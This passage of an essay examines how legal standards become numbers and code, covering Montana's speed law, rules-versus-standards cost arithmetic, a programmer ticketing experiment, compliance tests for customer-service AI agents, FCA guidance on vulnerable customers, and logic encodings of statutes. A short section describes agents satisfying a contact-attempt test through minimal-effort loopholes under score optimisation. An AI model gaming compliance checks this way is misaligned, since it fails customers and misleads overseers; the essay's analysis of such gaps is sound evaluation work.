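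## Speed limits as a standard, as a number and as code

When Kang and colleagues paraphrased the clause on checked bags, they turned a vague rule into a checkable one without announcing the change. The same change in traffic law was public and is well documented. Legislators have limited drivers' speed with a standard and with a number, and researchers have asked programmers to turn the number into code.

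### Eighty-five miles an hour on Highway 200

In the mid-1990s Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit on its open highways. People called the law "reasonable and prudent", but the Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions* (1995) required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" under the conditions. Drivers had to take into account the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead.

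The Montana Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes how this worked in one case. At about eight o'clock on the morning of Sunday, 10 March 1996, Rudy Stanko overtook a highway patrolman, Kenneth Breidenbach, on State Highway 200. Breidenbach followed him for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, then gave him a ticket. It was daylight, the road was dry, and there was almost no traffic. Stanko was driving a nearly new Camaro with suspension designed for high speeds, and he testified that he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident. But the road was narrow and had no shoulders, frost had buckled it in places, and hills and curves hid parts of it. Breidenbach thought 85 was unsafe there, but he gave no opinion on what speed would have been safe and found no other fault with the driving. Juries in the local Justice Court and then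 the District Court convicted Stanko.

Stanko argued that the law was so vague that it violated the due process clause of the state constitution. Four of the seven Montana justices agreed. They found that ordinary people couldn't tell what the law forbade, and that it gave police and juries so little guidance that each could apply a personal view. American courts strike down criminal laws as vague for either reason.

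Its best evidence came from the Attorney General, who was defending the law. When the justices asked what speed would have been reasonable for Stanko, the Attorney General could not give a number. They then asked what speed would certainly be lawful for a driver with a new car on a clear day, with a dry road and light traffic. He replied that it would depend on the place and, ultimately, on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers patrolled the state's roads, without specific guidelines on where a violation began. One justice concluded that the driver just doesn't know. The Attorney General conceded this but said that the statute provided "a lot of good guidance".

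That guidance was the list of factors, and the majority replied that the statute didn't specify how much weight each should have or whether some took priority. In a programmer's terms, Montana had published the inputs to a calculation but not the formula. The majority added that choosing a safe speed requires comparing sight distance with stopping distance. Highway engineers normally make that calculation before posting a sign, and the average driver isn't qualified to make it.

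The opinion shows how hard the calculation is. The majority counted in Stanko's favour that he had a clear view of at least 249 to 374 feet ahead, the distance at which Breidenbach had followed him without losing sight of the car. But a car at 85 miles per hour travels about 125 feet every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on dry asphalt (at 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity), the car needs roughly 530 feet to stop. Stanko may well have been able to see further than the minimum the court could establish, but the figure it cited does not support the view that his speed was safe.

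The court struck down the entire speed provision but noted that the state could still prosecute people for reckless or careless driving. A week later the Montana Supreme Court (1998) reversed the conviction of another driver, Leuchtman, without deciding whether the rule was vague in his case. His speed no longer mattered, because the earlier ruling had voided the standard even for drivers who had clearly violated it.

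Chief Justice Turnage dissented, arguing that the provision had been law since 1955 and that other drivers had apparently understood it for 43 years. But drivers also had a numerical limit for about half of that time, which weakens his argument. According to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an account by the local radio station KMPT, the national limit of 55 miles per hour took over in 1974, and Montana returned to its old standard only in 1995.

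Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, made a stronger objection. He emphasised the steep hills, the sharp curves, the field entrances that ranchers used, and the officer's testimony that nobody driving at 85 mph could have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill. In Hart's vocabulary, he placed Stanko's driving in the core of "unreasonable". People whose conduct a law plainly covers can't complain that it is unclear for somebody else, so on this view the court should not have reached the general question. The principle is sound, but its application here is doubtful, because the four justices in the majority had the same record and did not think the law plainly forbade 85 mph on that road.

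The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year, according to KMPT. In a later version of the Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions*, the limit on ordinary highways is 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night, and in urban districts it is 25. Drivers may exceed the limit by 10 miles per hour to overtake on a two-lane road in a marked passing zone. Stanko's speed of 85 would be illegal under this law in any weather and any car, so if he was driving safely, the limit is over-inclusive.

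A numeric limit can also be too high, for example for someone driving at 70 in fog. The legislature therefore kept the old standard for speeds below the maximum, so drivers must still slow down to whatever is "reasonable and prudent" under the conditions. A driver in fog knows the exact legal speed no better than Stanko did, so the court's complaint about notice seems to apply to this clause too. The problem matters less now because most drivers can rely on the posted number on a clear day.

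### When a number is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule usually takes more work to write, because somebody has to investigate in advance which conduct to allow. A standard usually takes more work to use, because before acting each person has to estimate what a court would decide, and the court then has to work out the answer for each case.

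The comparison between a rule and a standard therefore depends on how often the conduct occurs. Engineers can survey a curve once and put up a sign that thousands of drivers read every day with almost no effort. Without the sign, every driver has to guess and every contested ticket needs its own inquiry. A standard is better for rare conduct. A retailer would waste money writing detailed rules for closing the case of a customer whose town is being evacuated, because the situation may never arise. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

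The total cost of either form can be written as

`F + n(j + e)`

where F is the cost of drafting, n is the number of occasions, j is the average cost of judging one occasion, and e is the average loss from wrong outcomes. Suppose a retailer is choosing between "reasonable effort" and a fixed number of contact attempts as its condition for closing a case. All the figures below are invented. A reviewer needs several minutes to read a trace and decide whether the effort was reasonable, while a program checks the number for practically nothing. Each wrong outcome costs £30 in complaints and reopened cases.

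| | "Reasonable effort" | A number that fits fairly well | A number that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting (F) | £200 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Judging one closure (j) | £4.00 | £0 | £0 |
| Share of wrong outcomes | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Loss per closure (e) | £0.30 | £0.90 | £4.50 |
| Total for 500 closures | £2,350 | £6,450 | £8,250 |
| Total for 20,000 closures | £86,200 | £24,000 | £96,000 |

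The well-fitting number leads to three times as many mistakes as the reviewers make, but it is still much cheaper at 20,000 closures. It saves £3.40 per closure and costs £5,800 more to draft, so it pays for itself after about 1,700 closures. The badly fitting number never pays for itself, because it costs £4.50 per closure against £4.30 for the standard, and the gap grows with volume. Frequent conduct favours a number only if the number fits well enough, because frequency multiplies the mistakes as well as the savings.

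The figures also assume that reviewers read every trace. If they read one in 20, judging the standard costs only 20p per closure. The standard then costs 50p per closure in total if the share of wrong outcomes stays at 1%, which is cheaper than either number at any volume. But agents may well behave worse when reviewers skip 95% of their work. If wrong outcomes rose to 3%, the well-fitting number would again be cheaper, though only after 29,000 closures. A retailer therefore has a much stronger reason to choose a number if it wants a verdict on every trace than if it is satisfied with a sample.

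Rules don't have to fit poorly. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when somebody supplies the detail. Montana's lower limit at night and its allowance for overtaking add such detail, and each corrects a predictable error in using a single number. They also require more drafting and more facts to be established on each occasion (whether it was night, whether the road was a passing zone).

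A speed limit that fits the road poorly can also be hard to enforce. According to the National Academies' *Managing Speed*, most drivers have to regard a limit as legitimate and obey it voluntarily. Otherwise large numbers will ignore it, and attempts to enforce it will overwhelm the police and courts. Similarly, if an operating policy's tests fail too many sensible closures, reviewers could stop reading the alerts.

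### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Police officers make numerical speed limits fit better by overlooking small excesses. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) puts the usual tolerance at 5 to 10 miles per hour. A program allows no tolerance unless a programmer writes one in. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested what happens when programmers have to make that decision. Hartzog is a law professor, and the other three taught at West Point, the US military academy.

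The researchers recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute, using data from its on-board computer, and prepared a second file with realistic speed limits for the route. They then gave 52 programmers, all third-year computer science students at West Point, two weeks to work separately on software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", and another had to implement its intent. A third received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had both checked, and a spoken briefing on it.

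Every programmer in the experiment had the same exact figures for speed and limit. *Strict-ish liability*, a commentary on the experiment from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, reports that their programs still ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor took a reading every second and the car spent ten minutes above the limit, the strictest program would issue 600 tickets and the most lenient would issue none.

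An invented record shows how honest programmers can write programs that give such different results. The limit is 65, and ten readings taken a second apart are 64, 66, 67, 66, 65, 64, 66, 71, 66 and 64.

| The programmer's decision | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above 65 | 6 |
| One for each unbroken spell above 65 | 2 |
| One if the average speed is above 65 (it is 65.9) | 1 |
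| One for each spell, ignoring excesses of up to 5 | 1 |
| One for each spell, ignoring excesses of up to 10 | 0 |

The limit is simple to write as a trace predicate. `G(speed ≤ 65)` is false for this record, and none of its terms are vague. But a ticketing program also has to count offences, and the law never had to define a single offence because an officer with a speed gun sees a car once. Shay and her co-authors raise this question, and also ask whether the length of a spell of speeding should affect its seriousness. Agent evaluators have the same problem when they count violations. If an agent reads five fields of a stranger's profile in five calls, it has committed one breach or five, depending on a decision that the policy's author probably never made. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the share of runs with at least one violation, which doesn't require defining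 a single breach.

According to the paper's abstract, the specification reduced the differences between programs without eliminating them. This is useful to anyone who commissions such software, although a group can agree on a bad reading as easily as on a good one. The participants were students without legal training, working alone on a single recorded drive, so the full range of their results probably overstates how much professional systems would differ. But an engineer asked to write tests for an operating policy within a few days isn't in a much better position.

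Escher, Bilik and colleagues later studied 15 teams, nine of them made up only of computer scientists, as they translated law into software. *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of their paper, quotes their conclusion that the divide between computer science and law makes such work "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions".

Some of the students, especially those who had implemented the letter of the law, noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than a human officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), which covers Hartzog and Conti's talk on the work, reports that the programmers were asked afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own code. All but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

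Their reluctance doesn't prove that the programs were wrong. The Uehiro commentary distinguishes an algorithm that gets a fact wrong from one that gets the facts right in a case where some discretion would be preferable. Most of the strict programs seem to be the second kind, since the car really was above the limit at each reading. But the recorded commute also showed that hills could push a car over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly to it. Drivers can't fully prevent this, and a tolerance for it brings the code closer to the limit's purpose.

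Two years later, the same four researchers argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) that legislators wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that officers would overlook some violations, so leniency is part of how those laws work. They divided enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and proposed that whoever automates one stage should deliberately keep human judgement in another. A programmed tolerance can only partly replace that judgement. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which corrects one foreseeable unfairness, but a person still has to review the case of a driver who enters the junction to let an ambulance through.

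### Two attempts in 48 hours

An organisation that changes "Make a reasonable effort to reach the customer before closing the case" to "Make two attempts in 48 hours" has replaced a standard with a number, as Montana's legislature did. Its engineers then have to turn the number into code, as the students did. They have to decide whether a bounced email counts as an attempt, whether an email with an automatic text-message copy counts as one attempt or two, and whether "in 48 hours" limits the gap between the attempts or sets the time the customer has to respond.

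The table compares three encodings with a sensible reviewer's verdicts on four invented cases. Encoding 1 requires two attempts no more than 48 hours apart. Encoding 2 requires two attempts, with the case closed at least 48 hours after the earlier attempt. Encoding 3 is encoding 2, except that bounced messages don't count.

| What the agent did | Reviewer | Encoding 1 | Encoding 2 | Encoding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
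| Sent two emails a minute apart and closed the case within the hour | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Sent two emails a day apart to an address that bounced both, and closed the case on the third day | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Phoned on Monday, emailed on Thursday, closed the case the next Monday | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Phoned once; the customer said the problem was solved and the case could be closed | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

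All three encodings are defensible readings of the same five words. Encoding 1 gets every case wrong and penalises the agent that waited longest. Encoding 3 gets three of the four right. To get the last case right, a program would need to recognise that the customer agreed to the closure, which again requires interpreting speech unless the retailer gives customers a button for closing a case.

The proxy also creates a loophole that the standard did not. Under encoding 3, an agent can send a message at two in the morning, send another a minute later, wait two days and close the case. The agent passes if the address works, even if the customer wrote last week that she never reads that account and would like a phone call. The agent need not intend to cheat. If its developers adjust its instructions or training until the compliance score rises, they will tend to favour whatever satisfies the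 test with the least effort, and two quick emails take less effort than a well-timed call. Elkoussy and Perez measured the same effect in the refusals that raised scores on their test for identifiers.

Adding conditions helps against the tricks people have anticipated. An evaluator can require the agent to try different channels, make its attempts during the day, and use the customer's preferred contact. But each condition makes the rule longer and excludes some honest conduct (a customer may have only an email address). The agent can also still send two messages so vague that nobody would answer them.

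Montana's later statute offers a better model than an ever longer list. For closures, the rule would set a minimum instead of a maximum, requiring at least two attempts over 48 hours and, in any case, a reasonable effort. A program can check the minimum on every trace, and reviewers can apply the standard to a sample, which keeps review costs low, as the arithmetic above suggests. An agent that sends two empty messages would pass the automated check but fail the review. The retailer would have to report the two results separately, because a combined score would hide the failures that reviewers find.

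Some organisations will still prefer the number alone, for the reasons that persuaded the Montana majority. A vague rule doesn't warn people what will count against them, and it leaves the decision to whoever is judging. Fair warning matters less for an agent, which faces no criminal penalty, than it did for Stanko, but it still matters to the human staff who work under the same policy and to a supplier paid according to its agent's compliance. Customers also benefit, since they can plan around the company's attempts if they know it will try twice over two days.

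Who is judging also matters for agents. If one reviewer accepts a single email as reasonable and another wants a phone call, an agent's score can fall by ten points between two versions because the reviewer changed. With a fixed test, the score changes only when the agent's actions or the cases it received change. An organisation that needs to compare versions every week might reasonably accept a somewhat crude rule to get that consistency.

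Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the number serves the rule's purpose. A driver who stays just below 70 on a clear day does little harm if engineers chose 70 because it is generally safe. Similarly, an agent that tries to contact a customer exactly twice does little harm if two attempts usually reach the people who can be reached. The retailer can test this by making a careful third attempt, by phone, in a random sample of cases that met the two-attempt rule, and counting how many customers answer and still want help.

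## "If the customer seems vulnerable": guidance from the UK financial regulator

Montana's legislature replaced its speed standard with a number, and the invented retailer did the same with "reasonable effort". The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers, lenders and financial advisers, has kept a standard for the treatment of customers who need extra care. Firms that put AI agents on their phone lines have to turn that standard into instructions, which might include "If the customer seems vulnerable, slow down and offer a human."

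### A definition without a checklist

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (FG21/1, 2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It lists four "drivers" that increase the risk.

| Driver | Meaning | Some of the FCA's examples |
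|---|---|---|
| Health | Conditions that affect everyday tasks | Hearing impairment, addiction, severe illness |
| Life events | Upheavals in a person's life | Bereavement, job loss, domestic abuse |
| Resilience | Little ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks | Erratic income, low savings |
| Capability | Little knowledge of money matters, or little confidence with them | Poor literacy, poor digital skills |

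The FCA warns that its examples are not a complete list, and that people with these characteristics are not necessarily vulnerable. The definition also makes vulnerability depend partly on the firm. Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024), which the FCA commissioned, combined a survey of 1,500 people with 20 long interviews. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Louise, does not use the internet but manages well because she lives near a branch of her bank. If the bank closed that branch, her risk of harm would rise although nothing about her had changed.

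The FCA says it provides no checklist because firms differ too much across and within sectors. A pensions adviser should expect some clients to be old or ill, and a high-cost lender should expect some borrowers to have erratic incomes. Firms must use their own judgement. They need not take any of the specific actions in the guidance, but they must still comply with the FCA's Principles for Businesses, one of which requires them to treat customers fairly. By Kaplow's arithmetic, a rule is better for conduct as frequent as a call to a bank, so the FCA's choice makes sense only if any single rule would fit badly.

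Like Montana's old speed law, the guidance lists relevant factors without weighting them. But the FCA adds dozens of case studies of good and poor practice, and says it may use the guidance in enforcement to help decide whether a firm could reasonably have predicted that its conduct fell short. A bank with a compliance department can also study fifty pages of examples more easily than a driver can.

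In July 2023 the FCA raised its expectations with the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for all retail customers. According to the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), firms must design support that meets customers' needs and must not put unreasonable barriers in their way. They must also build in "appropriate friction", so that customers have a chance to understand and assess their options. "Slow down" in the invented policy is an instruction to add friction.

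The FCA then reviewed whether the older guidance still suited the new regime. Its *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* reports that the firms, trade associations, consumer groups and academics the FCA consulted found the guidance useful and suggested more case studies. The FCA published the case studies and did not change the guidance. In July 2026, it added a note to the guidance's web page referring firms to the Consumer Duty pages for its latest expectations.

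### "Vulnerable" and "seems"

The FCA describes vulnerability as a spectrum of risk that includes every customer. Encoding it as a yes-or-no condition requires a cut-off on that spectrum, and the right cut-off changes over time. A hospital stay may matter for a month, while long-term unemployment can drain a person's savings for years. The right cut-off also depends on the product and the channel. A hearing impairment can make a phone call impossible but make no difference in a web chat, and someone who bought insurance without help may need a lot of help to make a claim.

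The category is also very wide. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) reports that 26.4 million people, or 49% of UK adults, had characteristics of vulnerability in May 2024, down from 52% two years earlier. The estimate comes from 17,950 interviews, according to the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025). An agent that offered to connect everyone in this group with a human would make the offer in about half of its calls. The policy's author probably meant the smaller group whose circumstances matter in the conversation.

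The word "seems" makes the rule depend on what a listener would notice. The FCA expects staff to recognise a need if the customer has mentioned it, there are clear signs of it, or the customer's file notes it. If a customer briefly mentions something that could indicate vulnerability, staff should follow it up, for example by sensitively asking whether it affects what the customer needs. They don't have to search for vulnerability beyond that, and they may stop if the customer clearly doesn't want to talk about it. So an agent does not break the rule by missing a need that the customer completely hid.

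An agent can break the rule by failing to ask. Read literally, the sentence makes compliance easier for an agent that cuts customers off, since people who get no chance to speak rarely seem vulnerable. A sensible reading is that the rule applies when the customer would seem vulnerable to an attentive listener who followed up the signs. On that reading, the truth of the atom can depend on the answer to a question the agent never asked. Better logging cannot supply that answer, because the customer never gave it.

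An agent can ask a customer questions and still fail to take in the answers. In one of the FCA's examples of poor practice, a broker sold credit to an elderly woman in her home. The lender knew that she was vulnerable and phoned her several times to check her decision. She changed her mind during these calls but finally agreed, and the lender processed the loan. She had dementia, and the lender later wrote the loan off. The lender would have passed a test that required a note of her vulnerability, an extra call and an explicit "yes". The FCA faults both firms for giving too little weight to her confusion, which was evident on the calls.

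### One call, four encodings

Suppose a man phones his bank to close a fixed-term savings account early. The AI agent tells him he will lose £180 in interest. He says his wife always dealt with the accounts. A minute later he asks again how much he will lose, then tells the agent to do whatever it thinks best. The agent asks for a "yes", gets one and closes the account.

The bank could encode "seems vulnerable" in at least four ways.

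| Encoding | When it raises an alarm | Result on this call |
|---|---|---|
| Account flag | The customer's record contains a note of vulnerability | No alarm, because he has never told the bank anything |
| Keyword list | The customer uses a listed phrase, such as "I can't pay" or "passed away" | No alarm |
| Trained classifier | A model trained on past calls that reviewers labelled gives a score above 0.5 | Alarm when he repeats his question and the score reaches 0.6 |
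| Judging model with escalation | A language model with the policy and the conversation answers "yes"; if it is unsure, the agent asks a question, and a member of staff decides if doubt remains | Unsure after the remark about his wife, so the agent asks whether she still helps him |

With the fourth encoding, the man replies that his wife died three weeks ago, and the agent offers him a colleague who handles bereavements. The classifier also raises an alarm in time, but it gives no reason, so the agent may not know what to offer. A frozen classifier always gives the same output for the same call, so it comes close to being a trace predicate, although nobody can tell from it what conduct is required.

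Suppose instead that his wife is alive and on a business trip. The original call is identical, so the first three encodings give the same results, and the classifier's alarm is now false. The agent that closed the account without asking did equally badly in both versions, because it ignored the same remark. An evaluator should therefore grade an agent on what it could have noticed at the time.

The judging model loses some of its advantage when it grades a finished trace, because nobody can go back and ask the man about his wife. It can't determine whether he needed help, but it can still flag that the agent missed a chance to ask, which is enough to fail the agent under this rule.

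### A thousand calls

Suppose 1,000 people phone the bank and are representative of UK adults, so 490 have some characteristic of vulnerability. Suppose also that in 200 of those 490 calls, a careful human listener would find a reason to slow down and offer to bring in a colleague. The 200 and the detection rates below are invented. A missed customer is one of the 200 for whom the encoding raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm in any of the other 800 calls.

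| Encoding | Alarm rate in the 200 | Alarm rate in the other 800 | Missed customers | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account flag | 30% | 7.5% | 140 | 60 | 50% |
| Keyword list | 45% | 15% | 110 | 120 | 43% |
| Trained classifier | 75% | 10% | 50 | 80 | 65% |
| Judging model with escalation | 88.5% | 6% | 23 | 48 | 79% |

The last row combines two stages. The model outputs "yes" for 150 of the 200 calls, "no" for 20 and "unsure" for 30. For the other 800, it outputs "yes" for 40 and "unsure" for 80. Staff then review the 110 "unsure" calls and judge nine in ten correctly, which adds 27 correct alarms and 8 false ones.

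Survey data suggest that the account flag would miss most vulnerable customers, even without relying on invented rates. In the survey by Critical Research, only 42% of people in vulnerable circumstances had ever told any financial provider about them. Even if all of them had told this bank, and the bank had recorded it every time, it would have flags on only about 206 of the 490 vulnerable customers. The table assumes 120 flags, half of them for circumstances that have passed or don't matter in this call.

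The keyword list finds 30 more customers than the flag and raises 60 more false alarms, including one for a man who says "I can't pay with this card, the chip's broken". It is the better choice if missing a customer is worse than making two unnecessary offers of a human, which seems likely when most people can decline the offer in a few seconds. The judging model finds 27 more customers than the classifier and raises 32 fewer false alarms, but requires 110 checks by staff. The judging model's advantage comes entirely from the rates I assumed, and a real bank would have to measure those rates on its own calls. It would also need to know how consistently judging models apply a word like "vulnerable".

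Results also depend on how common the need is. On a phone line where only 40 in 1,000 calls need extra care, the same classifier would find 30 of those customers, miss 10 and raise 96 false alarms, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. A supplier's figures from debt-collection calls, where need is common, would be misleading about the product's performance on such a line. The definition matters too. If the bank counts everyone with a characteristic of vulnerability, even the careful listener, who finds a reason to act in only 200 calls, misses 290 people.

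Another option is to offer every caller a transfer to a human. This misses nobody but makes 800 unnecessary offers. A trace predicate can check that the offer was made without anyone having to judge who is vulnerable. The FCA makes a similar recommendation, that firms with automated phone services consider an "exit lane" to more help, because people with cognitive disabilities can find a helpline very difficult to use without one. But a standing offer helps only those who accept it. A man who tells the agent to do whatever it thinks best may well turn down the transfer too, so the agent still has to notice that it should slow down.

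The FCA found that most firms struggled to identify signs of vulnerability, particularly firms that deal with customers mainly online. Its examples of good practice in banks and building societies include using AI to help identify possible characteristics of vulnerability. This is evidence that the FCA accepts the method, but the FCA gives no error rates to show how well it works.

### What a recorded label costs

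A flag stays on the customer's account after the call ends, which can be a great help. Critical Research interviewed a blind customer, Bridget, whose financial providers repeatedly ask her to read out reference numbers because they never remember that she can't. The FCA found that call handlers at some banks and building societies didn't check the needs recorded in their own systems. This failure is easy to test for in an AI agent, because "read the customer's recorded needs before doing anything else" has the same form as the rule about verifying identity before a refund.

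However, many customers don't want a flag. According to the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms to get the right support* (2025), a quarter of people in vulnerable circumstances feel uncomfortable explaining them to a provider. Their reasons for keeping quiet include embarrassment (37%), not wanting different treatment (24%) and fear of a worse deal (23%). One of Critical Research's interviewees hasn't told his bank about his gambling addiction because he expects the bank to stop him gambling, and he doesn't want to deal with the problem that way.

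Some of these worries are reasonable. In one of the FCA's cases, staff assume that a man's cerebral palsy affects his mind, so they talk to his wife instead of him, although he knows more about financial services than she does. A flag on his record could spread the same mistake to every employee and agent that opens it. The FCA suggests that firms avoid the word "vulnerable" when they talk to customers.

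Data protection law adds another difficulty. Information about health is "special category data" under the General Data Protection Regulation, so a firm needs both a lawful basis for processing it and a separate condition, such as explicit consent. The FCA warns that a note about an adjustment may count as health data if a reader could infer the condition from it. It also tells firms to distinguish facts from assumptions and to keep the data no longer than necessary. A classifier that writes "possible depression" on an account after one call creates health data that the customer never supplied and may not know about.

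The bank could use alarms only during the call and store only the support a customer asks for, such as letters in large print. The FCA says firms may record the support instead of the vulnerability. Recording the support also makes compliance easier to check, because somebody uses judgement once and a program can then confirm that every letter went out in large print. For temporary needs, the FCA praises an energy supplier whose staff agree a review date with the customer and set a reminder. Without a review, the bank might still treat the widower as newly bereaved years later.

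### Fixed triggers and outcomes

Firms have good reasons to want fixed triggers, such as a list of phrases that always leads to an offer of a human. Staff and agents know what to do, customers who say the same thing get the same offer, and the firm can show the regulator that it followed its procedure in every call. A list can also protect customers from a listener's prejudices, for example when a call handler mistakes a strong accent for confusion. The FCA's guidance includes a list of phrases to listen for, among them "I can't read my bill" and "I hate these press buttons". In its later review, the FCA criticised firms for unclear thresholds for acting on poor outcomes, and one of its suggested questions is what would be "reasonable trigger points for action".

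The FCA objects to relying on procedure alone. It found staff who kept to standard processes with acutely distressed people, and a firm that required a customer to visit a branch to prove their identity when this wasn't feasible. It also notes that data on whether staff followed the firm's process for handling calls does not directly measure outcomes for customers. The same criticism applies to a trace predicate that checks whether the agent offered a human after a listed phrase. An agent can satisfy it every time even if most of the people who need help never use a listed phrase.

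In the FCA's survey of wealth managers for 2023/24, 24% of portfolio managers with retail clients and 49% of firms with retail stockbroking clients had not identified a single vulnerable customer. Their clients may be richer than average, but wealth doesn't prevent illness or bereavement, so these figures show how badly identification can fail. A firm can catch this kind of failure without judging any individual call, by comparing its alarm rate with the rate it expects. If the invented bank's list raises two alarms in 1,000 calls when reviewers of a sample would expect about 200, the list isn't working.

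The FCA also wants vulnerable customers to get outcomes as good as everyone else's. Like "treat similar customers alike", this requirement applies to many traces together. It also requires the firm to know which customers are vulnerable, and any it misses distort the comparison because they are counted among the others. In the survey, 44% of people in vulnerable circumstances reported a negative experience with a financial firm, against 33% of other people. If these rates hold for the bank's 1,000 callers and the bank has identified only the 206 who disclosed, the remaining 284 vulnerable callers raise the rate among "other" customers to about 37%, and the measured gap is seven points instead of eleven.

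The true distortion is probably larger, because customers who disclose tend to have better experiences than those who don't. If 40% of the 206 had negative experiences, and the rate for all 490 were still 44%, the measured gap would be only two points. The bank could avoid the problem by confidentially surveying a random sample of customers about their circumstances and treatment, and never copying the answers to their accounts.

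## Health-privacy law written in logic, with questions left for people

A bank that can't define "vulnerable" can still write the rest of its rule as a formula and leave that one word for a listener to judge. Computer scientists have tried the same approach on whole statutes. They translate a law's conditions, exceptions and deadlines into logic, have a program check what it can from the records, and leave the remaining questions to people.

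### A citizenship law as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a translation of about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules of the form "A if B and C". The rules use the logic behind Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states rules and the computer searches for a proof. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation over two months without legal help. The working demonstration had about 150 rules, and the team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500.

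Under one rule, a person born in the UK after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from the conclusion that he is and works backwards. It replaces each defined term with its definition until only undefined terms are left, then prompts the user for facts such as Peter's date of birth and his father's name.

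The Act also contains phrases it doesn't define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". They appear only at the lowest level of detail, so they become atoms with no further rules beneath them. Sergot and colleagues assumed that each vague condition held and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". An official then only has to decide whether the condition holds, without working through the whole statute. They handled ministerial discretion in much the same way. Where the Act lets the Secretary of State extend a limit from twelve months to six years, they wrote a second rule with the extra condition that he has decided to do so. They left out rules of thumb drawn from past cases, which could have settled more questions but would not have covered every case.

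Missing facts caused more trouble than vague words. The program normally treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, which works well for exceptions because most people don't fall under them. But the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If both parents are unknown, a direct translation would conclude that neither qualifies and deny the baby citizenship, the opposite of what the drafters intended. Sergot and colleagues rewrote the clause so that the parents' status matters only once both have been identified. Evaluators of agents make a similar choice when information is missing from a trace. For example, Kang and colleagues' verifier treated every confirmation it had no record of as missing.

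### Clauses that permit and clauses that forbid

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits when hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities" may disclose a patient's health information. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates the rule's disclosure requirements into logic, along with those of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers customer data held by financial firms. With the legal text and explanations, the two translations run to about 120 pages.

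Their logic, PrivacyLFP, represents a history as a sequence of states in which people and organisations send messages and take on roles. The atom `send(p1, p2, m)` means that p1 is sending message m to p2. The logic has a clock and operators for time like those in the refund formula, including some that refer to the past. A formula can therefore require that a patient consented at some earlier time, or that a reply came within 30 days.

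DeYoung and colleagues sort the clauses by whether they permit or forbid. A permitting clause allows a disclosure *if* a condition holds, for example if the purpose is the patient's treatment. A forbidding clause allows one *only if* a condition holds, for example psychotherapy notes only with the patient's authorisation. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the permitting clauses and N₁, N₂ and so on the forbidding ones, then

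`lawful = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)`

A disclosure needs at least one permission and must satisfy every prohibition. HIPAA's 84 clauses on disclosure consist of 58 permissions, 7 prohibitions and 19 exceptions. An exception to a prohibition offers another way to comply, so "or" joins it to the clause. For example, a therapist who wrote psychotherapy notes may use them for treatment without authorisation. An exception to a permission adds a requirement, so "and" joins it. For example, a hospital may report domestic abuse, but it must tell the victim about the report.

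Writing a law in logic can improve it even if nobody ever runs the formulas. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricts what an outside company may do with customer data received from a bank. If that company passes the data to another, the restriction no longer applies, because the second company did not receive the data from a bank. DeYoung and colleagues consider this a loophole and offer a formula that traces data back to its origin through any number of companies. They could find the loophole without interpreting any vague words because the fault is in the structure of the clause.

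### One clause, six atoms

The HIPAA clause §164.512(f)(4) lets a hospital that suspects a crime alert the police to a patient's death and disclose health information. DeYoung and colleagues write this clause as six atoms joined by "and".

| Atom | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The sender is acting as a covered entity | The organisation's own records |
| The recipient is acting as a law-enforcement official | An up-to-date directory of contacts |
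| The patient has died | The register of deaths |
| The information is protected health information | Machine-readable tags, or somebody who reads the message |
| The purpose is to notify the police of the death | A purpose label, or somebody who reads the message |
| The sender believes that the death may be the result of a crime | A person |

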